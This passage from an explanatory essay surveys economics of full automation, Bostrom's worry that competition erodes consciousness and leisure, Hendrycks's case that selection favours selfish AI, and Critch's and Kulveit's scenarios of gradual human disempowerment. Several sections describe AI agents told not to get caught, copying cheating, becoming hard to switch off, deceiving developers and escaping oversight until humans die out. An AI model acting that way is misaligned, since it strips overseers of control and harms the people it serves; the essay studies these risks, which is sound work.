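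The proof also concerns only the total, so individual trades can still lose badly during the transition. Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. If compute is scarce, firms already know how to automate a job but wait until it is worth the compute, so workers have time to move and wages change smoothly. If nobody yet knows how to automate the job, firms adopt a method as soon as someone finds one, and workers who had earned a scarcity premium for doing what machines could not suddenly lose it.

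### Why comparative advantage gives little protection

Economists often answer fears of automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. An architect who cleans faster than her cleaner still gains by hiring him, because cleaning would take time away from her architecture. By the same reasoning, machines that were better than people at every task would still gain by leaving some tasks to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a common form of this hope, in which people are to AGI as ants are to people, but AGI still trades with people because its own time is valuable.

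Restrepo accepts that the trade would continue but argues that people could keep a field to themselves only if growth did not need more of it. Suppose only people ran power stations and machines did everything else. Compute would grow every year but the number of people would not, so factories would multiply while the supply of electricity stayed the same. Electricity would become so valuable that somebody would use compute to produce it.

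Ricardo's principle allows for this. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large one may produce both goods, and its costs then set the prices. The small country still gains from trade, but it cannot charge more than it would cost the large country to do the work itself.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that a person can always find work by accepting low enough pay, but the theory does not imply that this pay will be enough to buy food.

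### Leontief's horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the horse's had when tractors arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but the value of a day's hauling no longer covered the cost of feeding and stabling a horse for the day.

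The comparison with horses works well for the price of labour but not for what happens to the labourer, because a horse owned nothing and could not vote. Its earnings went to a farmer, who decided whether to feed it, sell it or breed from it. A driver who loses his or her job can live on savings or a spouse's income, and can vote for a party that promises a pension.

Many people own very little, however, so the main difference between them and horses is that they can vote. Restrepo suggests both a universal income, which resembles Moravec's pension, and treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

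### Wages below subsistence

Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the economy depends on some other limited resource, because the islanders would have to compete for it with everyone else. They need land to live on, for example, and a company that wanted it for a data centre could outbid them.

Barnett bases his pessimistic case on such resources. Suppose labour earns 60% of an economy's income, capital 30% and land 10%. Machines that can do any job multiply the workforce by a thousand, and investors multiply the capital by a thousand, but the amount of land stays the same. Output rises about 500-fold. Because it takes a thousand times as many workers, human and mechanical, to produce that output, each worker's wage halves. Landowners' rents rise 500-fold.

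Barnett expects better technology to make up the loss for a time, perhaps for many years, but he doubts that it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, the number of machines can keep rising and wages can keep falling. If all workers were human, wages would stop falling around subsistence, because hungry populations shrink. Machines would remove that floor, since wages could fall as low as the cost of running a machine.

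Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People might still live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he is not predicting starvation.

His argument supports the longer forecast better than the shorter one. Land and other natural resources earn a small share of income today, and in the example wages halved only after the workforce grew a thousandfold. A crash within 20 years would more likely come from his other mechanism, in which machine workers multiply faster than the railways, factories and tools they need. If the workforce in the example grew a thousandfold and capital did not grow, wages would fall by 94%. But machine workers could build factories and railways too, and Barnett admits that this might offset much of the effect.

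Restrepo and Barnett disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo calculates that wages and rents combined would still rise even if land were scarce, and adds that people own the land. This would be more reassuring to people who own land than to those who rent it, because the total includes rents.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, sort existing models by how well machines can replace people. When machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise as machines accumulate, even though labour's share of income falls. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stay flat when labour and capital are the only inputs, and can fall when land is scarce.

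In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell turned this into a grid, assuming that a machine economy can make everything people consume and that machine technology improves while the technology that helps people does not.

| If inputs double, output | People and machines still complement each other a little | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Either way | Wages fall |
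| Doubles | Wages rise | Either way |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Restrepo's economy belongs in the middle of the right-hand column of the grid, and Barnett's long run belongs in the cell above it. Trammell thinks people often assume the upper cell's conditions without noticing when they ask who would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. But if doubling the inputs doubles output, that kilowatt-hour can produce many valuable things, so electricity becomes expensive and the person's wage can hold up. Barnett replied that the grid's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, so he and Trammell disagree about how likely those conditions are.

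Trammell also found that wages could fall even when land is plentiful and people still complement machines, because investors choose between different kinds of capital. Suppose a clothing company can buy sewing machines for its tailors or build a factory with no staff. As the return on the unstaffed factory rises, the company replaces only the sewing machines that yield at least as much. The tailors are equally skilled but have worse tools, so they produce less and earn less. He thinks whether wages fall depends on how fast each kind of technology improves, which nobody can work out from theory alone.

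### Who pays for the machines

Restrepo assumes that compute grows without explaining who builds it. Thompson and colleagues consider this the main gap in his account of the transition. They report that the yearly improvement in performance per dollar of ordinary processors fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown, making the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. If both sources of progress stopped, each increase in computing power would cost proportionally more, and employers might keep hiring people for decades to do jobs that machines could do only at a higher price.

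Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that workers now provide part of the investment by saving some of their wages, for instance in pension funds. If machines replace workers too quickly, some of the savings that pay for more machines are lost. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of capital and machine workers save enough of the income they earn from them to maintain the machines and automate further, without any savings from wages.

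An economy can reach breakaway while getting poorer. Suppose output is 100 and owners receive 50, of which they save 40%, leaving them 20 to invest. The next round of automation costs 22, so they need 2 from workers. The new machines perform rather poorly, and output falls to 98. But owners now receive 60 and save 24, so they can pay for another round at a cost of 23 without money from workers.

Their model also explains why many jobs could remain after machines can do most of the tasks in them. A job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If every job had ten core tasks and machines could do 90% of all tasks, spread randomly across jobs, 65% of jobs would still need a person. If machines could do 99% of tasks, fewer than 10% of jobs would. Total pay would shrink as jobs disappeared, but the people still employed could each earn more.

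The model assumes fixed saving rates and gives no date for breakaway, but it shows that an economy could still need workers' savings after it had stopped needing most of their work. Breakaway would end that dependence too.

### Whether people would have to check the work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds directly to Restrepo and concludes that the economy would still need human work. It argues that the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify what machines produce. An economy that added machine workers without enough human checking would fill up with output that looked useful but was not, such as bridge designs nobody had tested. People would therefore move into setting goals, checking results and accepting legal liability.

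This argument disputes Restrepo's first premise rather than his reasoning, since checking is also work and AGI as he defines it could do it. Machines already do some checking well: the AI inspector in Vaid's experiments rejected nearly every cheat. The argument is stronger for jobs that depend on trust. A bank may want a person to sign off its accounts because a court can punish that person, and because a machine checker might share a hidden fault with the machine that wrote the accounts. If so, people would keep those jobs for as long as the law or the customer required a human signature.

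### Jobs up to 2026

No economy meets Restrepo's premises yet, so current data cannot test his long-run results, but they can show whether employers have begun to need fewer workers.

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of American workers through June 2026 and compared occupations by how much of their work AI can do. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers had mostly cut back on hiring rather than laid workers off, and base pay had hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

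The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in the government's household survey. They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with unemployment in earlier summers, among older graduates and among young people without a degree. It had not risen significantly on any of these comparisons, even when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

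Both studies can be right. If a graduate fails to get a programming job and works in a café instead, young people's employment in exposed occupations falls without unemployment rising. She has still lost something, because entry-level jobs are also how people learn a profession.

Results from France are consistent with this. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more sharply since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms.

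In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published a larger estimate, that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would have produced (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Extending an old trend is a weak method because the gap includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

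There is therefore fairly good evidence of some harm to young people entering exposed occupations, but little sign of a fall in overall employment. These data lag behind the technology because employers take months or years to reorganise around a new tool, so payrolls in June 2026 mostly reflect what firms had learned to do with older, weaker models.

### Productivity up to 2026

If machines were already freeing growth from labour, output per hour should be rising quickly. American productivity growth has picked up from about 1.5% to 2.2% a year, but this is still slower than in 1995–2004, when it was nearly 3%. EIG (2026), a think tank in Washington, calculates that ten years of growth at 2.2% rather than 1.5% would leave income per person 7% higher.

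AI may have contributed little to the pickup. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, judge that it probably has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that excludes gains from adding equipment and from using workers and machines more intensively. This measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

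So far, AI has affected the economy mainly through the building of data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumed that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, so the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Construction and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These figures leave out any work that AI does, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from it "debatable and not large".

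Machines that can do a job raise productivity only after firms have reorganised around them. Even so, an economy that can grow without workers would have to produce far more per hour of human work than today's economy does.

### Unnecessary for growth

When Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed", he means that output would barely fall if people stopped working. This is close to obsolescence but milder, because some people still have jobs that nobody has bothered to automate. He worries about how this would affect people, because work has given them the sense that others depend on their efforts. Even a potter whose pots sell well may miss that sense.

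Succession would require much more than growth without human labour. Output in Restrepo's model includes only what somebody values, and Thompson and colleagues point out that his production function covers consumers' tastes as well as technology. In the model, people own the compute and receive the income, and their purchases determine what the machines make. If everyone died, a data centre might keep running, but its output would have no value in the model because there would be no customers to want it.

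Families and countries do not replace children and pensioners for earning nothing, but both groups depend on others who care about them or on rights that others enforce. In Restrepo's economy almost everyone would be in that position, and machines would enforce the rights, since he lists policing and national security among the bottleneck work that compute takes over.

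## Bostrom's warning that competition could remove what people value

In Restrepo's economy, machines make what people want, so there have to be people who want things. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described how competition could remove those people too. In his scenario, a civilisation grows richer and cleverer but loses everyone able to enjoy the results, without any machine rebellion or disaster.

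### The Panglossian view

Bostrom argues against the belief that biological and technological evolution tend towards what is good. He calls it Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that everything is for the best. The belief has some appeal because evolution turned single cells into animals that think and feel, and technology has since given billions of people long and comfortable lives.

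One objection is that this progress may have been luck. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolved. All observers would then live on the remaining 0.1% and look back on an unbroken record of progress. They would see the same record if progress were nearly certain, so they could not tell from it whether their own progress was luck.

Bostrom spends most of the paper on another objection. Even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, the conditions that made intelligence advantageous may not last. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that things will go well, though he does not predict that they will go badly.

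### Renting the parts of a mind

Bostrom's first scenario, like Hanson's, begins with uploads. Engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more other modules and so earn more, which spreads the standard.

An upload who does her own accounts then finds it cheaper to buy time on somebody else's arithmetic module. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and makes her personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they lose ground to more efficient competitors.

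Each of these purchases is as ordinary as hiring an accountant. But a mind that has outsourced all its functions is only a collection of modules, and it may be that neither the modules nor the collection feels anything. Bostrom compares it to a corporation. Most people assume that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of its staff, and they close one without guilt when it no longer serves anybody. By the same assumption, a mind made of unconscious modules would have no feelings at all.

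The result would be a society of enormous wealth with "nobody there to benefit". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called it a Disneyland without children. He objects to the machines' lack of consciousness, not to their replacing biological humans, because he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Some of those who welcome machine successors deny that the machines' value depends on consciousness.

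The scenario assumes that minds can easily be divided into modules that work well in other combinations. If an arithmetic module works well only with the language module it developed alongside, the most efficient unit may still be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no reason to count on it. Human minds evolved with no way to copy a skill from one brain to another or join two brains with a fast cable, and software would not have these limits.

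Companies face a similar choice. A furniture maker may hire outside cleaners but keep its own designers, because explaining every design to a contractor would cost more than it saved. An upload might likewise rent a module for arithmetic but keep her own judgement. How much of her own mind she kept would depend on the cost of connecting modules, which engineers would be working to reduce.

### All work and no fun

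In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but give up whatever does not help them compete. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, friendship and sport among the things that make life worth living. People evolved to enjoy these things when doing so helped them survive and have children. A worker that runs as software may do better without that enjoyment. Bostrom imagines a future of "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

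Bostrom argues that people can have leisure today because their desires differ from those evolution would now favour. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but very few men do this. Most couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. If uploads copied themselves freely, their numbers could double within days, and incomes would fall towards subsistence, as in Hanson's economy.

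Play might survive as a form of advertising. Only a healthy peacock can carry a large tail, so the tail shows peahens that he is healthy, which they cannot check directly. An upload's wit might likewise show that she has intelligence to spare. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much of what people value. Many such displays attract mates, and software can reproduce without them. Lenders already check borrowers' bank statements instead of judging them by their watches, and an auditor able to inspect a mind would not need wit as evidence of its intelligence. The displays that survived might also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

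Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates the danger with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated this many times. The strands no longer had to infect anything, so those that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

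The strand could shrink so far because Spiegelman supplied everything else it needed, including the enzyme that copied it. Workers have to remain useful to somebody, so competition would not reduce them to almost nothing, but it might leave them highly skilled and without any pleasures. Even that may overstate the loss, because Bostrom himself lists scientific discovery as a worthwhile activity, and a worker who enjoys solving problems may solve more of them.

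### What one percentage point does

A small disadvantage can be decisive if it lasts. Suppose two populations start at the same size. One grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 9% because it spends a little on music and holidays.

| Years | Slower population's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 250 | 9% |
| 500 | 1% |

The slower population still grows to about five billion billion times its original size after 500 years. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between two meanings of being outcompeted: losing what you have, and losing only your share of the whole. He thinks even a falling share would be a disaster, because the faster population would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. He is counting lives that never happen as a loss, so someone who cares only about those who exist could see nothing wrong with the slower population's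 situation.

But no population can grow at these rates for long on one planet. Once all the land and energy are in use, a group whose share shrinks has fewer resources. The faster-growing population can then expand only by buying or seizing what others hold. Bostrom doubts that property law would stop it, since a powerful group can get the law changed.

The figures assume that the gap never closes. If holidays made the slower population more inventive, there might be no gap at all.

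### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

One remedy would be to stop joyless competitors from appearing. Error-correcting codes could prevent accidental changes when minds are copied, but minds also change by learning and combining modules, in ways nobody can fully predict. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no ethical way of removing them.

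Bostrom therefore prefers to change economic incentives. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidise minds that keep their own. It would not have to ban unconscious machines, which could make everyone richer as long as they did not crowd out conscious minds.

Bostrom doubts that it would be enough for individuals to pay for their own pleasures. Stronger competitors might rob them, and their descendants might lose interest in those pleasures. Free-riding is also a problem. A million people may all want there to be happy beings in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

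A single country could not solve the problem either. If it taxed outsourcing and its neighbour did not, the neighbour would grow faster, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". The communities Moravec describes have the same trouble when they try to tax robot companies. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code, if nearly everyone held it and it included ways of enforcing itself. A singleton could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its basic rules.

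Bostrom acknowledges that the remedy could lead to an oppressive regime that is global and permanent. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* cites Bryan Caplan, Hanson's critic, on why such a regime might last. Its rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. A singleton that protected pleasure by ending competition would therefore also remove a check on bad government. Sotala expects every attempt to build a benign singleton to fail.

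### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects the winning AIs to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others whether or not they intend to, whereas the winners in Bostrom's scenarios feel nothing or enjoy nothing.

In his story, companies give AI agents a goal and some limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and sometimes earns more, so other companies copy it. Managers check the agents' decisions carefully at first, but stop after finding no mistakes for months. Later, a company finds it easy to switch off an agent that writes advertisements but very hard to switch off one that runs the payroll. The agents that remain are the ones people cannot easily remove, even if nobody designed them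 to protect themselves.

Animals and people often cooperate because they need each other, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems will need people less and less. As an illustration, he writes that a jury may judge better than a single expert, but not if some of the jurors are toddlers. He also doesn't think the outcome would be good for the AI systems, since selection could trap them in endless arms races with one another.

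His evidence that competition is already eroding safety comes from the history of AI. The engineers who built Deep Blue could read its rules. AlphaZero, a later program, taught itself chess by playing against itself, and language models have picked up abilities that their developers neither planned nor expected. This shows that developers gave up understanding in exchange for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish, because a system that nobody understands may still be obedient.

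### The conditions for selection in 2026

Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differential success. He points out that inheritance requires only that each version resemble the one before, so machines need not have offspring.

AI systems in 2026 vary because several companies sell competing models and customers adapt them with their own instructions and tools. But thousands of agents may run on a single model and share its faults, so there is less variety than one would expect from the number of agents.

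Models also inherit traits, because developers reuse code, data and training methods from one model to the next. Agents can inherit traits by imitation too, as when agents in Vaid's experiments copied their teammates' cheating.

Some models also succeed more than others for reasons besides how well they work. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model with a warm and flattering manner. Users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that a product could survive because people are reluctant to let it go. But the decision was still OpenAI's, and it removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

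All three conditions therefore hold, at least weakly. But Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection comes in degrees. It is most powerful when small changes build up along separate lines of descent, and AI developers disrupt those lines whenever they copy a rival or start afresh. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed with one another. Even AI systems that redesigned themselves would probably do so with foresight, leaving little role for blind selection.

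However, developers may not keep control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, when control over reproduction is imperfect, selection favours whatever can escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Unlike farmers breeding cattle, AI developers also select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them.

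Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would fake obedience only if it already had selfish aims, and Hendrycks was using selection to explain those aims. This is a good objection to his explanation, but as they admit, it would offer little reassurance if the aims arose in some other way.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable test of when a deployed system becomes able to evolve. Without one, regulators could not tell which systems needed controls on copying.

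The reply that developers do the selecting works much better against Hendrycks than against Bostrom. Developers have good reason to reject an agent that empties its owner's bank account, but no commercial reason to reject an obedient one that feels nothing or never plays. Bostrom's uploads also chose every module they rented, so they were not victims of blind selection.

### Competing now and enjoying later

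The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that those who value pleasure need not fall behind, because they can postpone it. If the slower of the two populations above postponed its holidays and also grew by 10% a year, it would still have half of the total after 500 years.

Shulman gives the example of two civilisations racing to settle space. One cares only about spreading, and the other wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can send out the same fast probes as the first, with an added instruction to start creating those lives once there is nowhere left to go. The instruction would take up a tiny part of each probe's memory. If it slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. The race would also end, because the expansion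 of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

This reply is strong for probes that carry fixed instructions but weaker for an economy of minds that learn. Error correction can keep an instruction intact for billions of years, but the minds that read it may no longer care about following it. After 500 years of unbroken work, a population might regard its founders' love of music as a quaint superstition. If its workers were conscious and miserable during that time, their suffering would also count against the eventual reward.

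Those who put off what they value until they have outcompeted others also need to know when they can safely stop competing. A company that plans to pay for art once it has beaten its rivals may always have another rival. Settlers in space can safely stop expanding only if they can defend what they hold against neighbours who have spent everything on growth.

### Whether consciousness is useful

Competition would preserve consciousness if minds worked better with it. Evolution produced conscious people, which suggests that consciousness, or something that always comes with it, was useful. If any mind that combines sight, memory and planning in the right way is conscious, engineers who build a capable robot will make it conscious whether they mean to or not.

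But evolution had to work with neurons. Bostrom argues that the best design for a brain may no longer be the best once engineers can copy and recombine its parts, just as aircraft fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. Nobody knows whether the best designs would be conscious. Someone who hires a translator module can check the translation but not whether the module feels anything, so the market would keep consciousness only if it came with a quality that buyers could detect.

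### Whether humanity will choose its future

Assadi asks a broader question than Bostrom. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad.

His main example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their populations grew and they won the fights over territory. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. People today may be glad of the result, since they are far richer than any hunter-gatherer, but they are judging it as heirs of the winners, much like Bostrom's observers on the lucky planets.

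Modern countries often seem free to ignore competition. Many restrict nuclear power, for example, although Assadi thinks it would make them more competitive. He suspects this freedom is temporary. Technology now changes so quickly that selection has little time to eliminate habits that make a country less competitive, but it would have plenty of time if progress slowed.

Bostrom considers three ways to prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government. The second is strong coordination between independent powers, which can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along by one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves. The third is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a community live as it liked without fear of its neighbours. Some hunter-gatherers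 on remote islands kept their way of life until farmers had ships that could reach them.

Future technology might make coordination easier. Rival powers could, for instance, build robots together to enforce their treaties. But each side would have to trust the shared design, and a 2015 programming contest showed how hard that is. Entrants had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads correctly but would accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

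Assadi turns his analysis into a lower limit on the probability (*P*) of an evolutionary future:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, if no world government) × *P*(no strong defence, if neither)

He gives no figures for the probabilities on the right. Someone who put each at 60% would get a lower limit of 22%. Someone who put each at 20% would get 0.8%, so moderate confidence in each safeguard is enough to bring the limit below 1%. But that person would have to be 80% sure that countries would coordinate if they had failed to unite, and 80% sure of strong defences if they had failed to do either.

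The result is only a lower limit because a world government could end competition but might decide not to. The safeguards would also have to last, and even a world government that survived for a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life. The formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to AI first, which would reduce the total.

Assadi doubts that people can do much about the danger. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to resist it will probably achieve little. He thinks promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government, which could turn into a global tyranny.

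## How people could lose influence gradually, without any takeover

Bostrom's uploads lose what they value through competition between kinds of minds that nobody has built yet. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote that ordinary companies could do similar damage much sooner, with software that managers would be glad to buy.

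### The production web

The story begins with a program that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also supervise their staff and settle quarrels. Companies that use it make deals faster, so their competitors have to buy it too, and in time it replaces some chief executives.

The most automated companies trade more and more with one another. Materials suppliers, builders and power companies join manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a network of companies that supply one another and need no human input. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to itself. Within a few years nearly all the human staff have left, with generous retirement packages.

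At first the public does very well. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because competition law mostly depends on whether consumers are worse off. The companies find banks too slow and switch to their own digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even the board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving the public or just placating it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people cannot live without them. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen until no humans are left.

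Critch describes several versions. In one, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, but countries with strict rules relax them because countries with loose rules are booming. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives them, whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Persuading one company to hold back would likewise change very little.

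### Whether loyal machines would let this happen

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that Critch never explains how the shareholders lose out. A company whose software pursued its shareholders' goals would still automate everything, trade at machine speed and reinvest nearly all its profits, so it would grow about as fast as any rival. It would also pay out the money when the shareholders asked for it. Competition explains why companies produce and save so much, but not why the proceeds would benefit nobody. If drinking water ran short, the company's software would put as much effort into securing water as into securing electricity.

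Christiano also thought that owners could afford to spend a little on themselves. If investors on average save 99% of their income and one owner saves 95%, he estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. His estimate is too pessimistic. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the owner would keep about 69% of the original share.

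Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and has to be maintained. In his version, the board at first meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer. The automated executive may even warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to carry on. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but none can risk doing so alone. Critch therefore wanted more researchers to work on how companies and countries reach agreements, rather than only on making each machine loyal.

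He added that nearly perfect alignment may not be enough. If each step preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, almost none of it would remain after a million steps. But errors compound like this only if nothing corrects them, and a loyal program that detected its own drift would try to correct it.

Christiano considered a program misaligned if it keeps its owners content from week to week while drifting away from what they really want. He saw preventing this as the main purpose of alignment research, so he thought Critch had described a failure of alignment and blamed it on competition.

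The two positions are closer than they look, because both depend on how hard it is to check a machine's goals. If a board could confirm in an afternoon that its software still had the right goals, rivals would gain little by skipping the check. If checking took months, careful companies would fall behind. At present nobody can do it reliably in any amount of time, which supports Critch's position.

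Carl Shulman, who had argued that people can postpone their pleasures without being outcompeted, agreed with Christiano. He argued that a few governments control most of the world's economy and military power, and that they have regulated companies and invaded countries for much weaker reasons than their own survival. Honest AI advisers would warn those governments that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that, within the century, rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3%.

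Shulman's argument is strong when the danger is death and somebody can foresee it. A government would have much less reason to act if its citizens were comfortable and only losing influence.

### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from companies to whole societies. They assume no hostile machine, no secret plan and no sudden jump in what AI can do. Their argument has six parts:

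1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.
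5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A woman who stops buying a café's bad coffee exerts explicit control over the economy. She also exerts implicit control, because somebody needs her work and pays her for it, and that money gives growers, shippers and baristas a reason to serve her. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit control does the most to keep institutions serving people's interests. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

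| System | What people can do on purpose | Why the system has needed them | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strike, boycott, choose what to buy | They do the work and spend the wages | Labour, and many decisions about spending and investment |
| Culture | Teach, criticise, moderate | Ideas spread only through people | Writing, recommending and keeping people company |
| State | Vote, protest, go to court | They pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials | The tax base, policing and much legal work |

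### Economy, culture and state

In the economy, the competition in Critch's story pushes companies to adopt AI, which they don't have to pay a minimum wage. The shift away from human workers can begin before AI is able to replace them. A student who expects software to do accounting in ten years will not train as an accountant, and a firm that expects the same will not pay to train her. Accountants then become scarce, which gives the firm another reason to buy the software. As in Restrepo's economy, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues add that people would also leave more of the decisions about what to buy and build to AI.

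In their account of culture, ideas compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, an idea that did its followers too much harm has tended to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members had to be celibate, had thousands of followers in the nineteenth century and now have almost none. If AI systems could pass ideas to one another, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed.

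Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and other companies' models could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney still depended on people to spread it, which they did because they found it fascinating.

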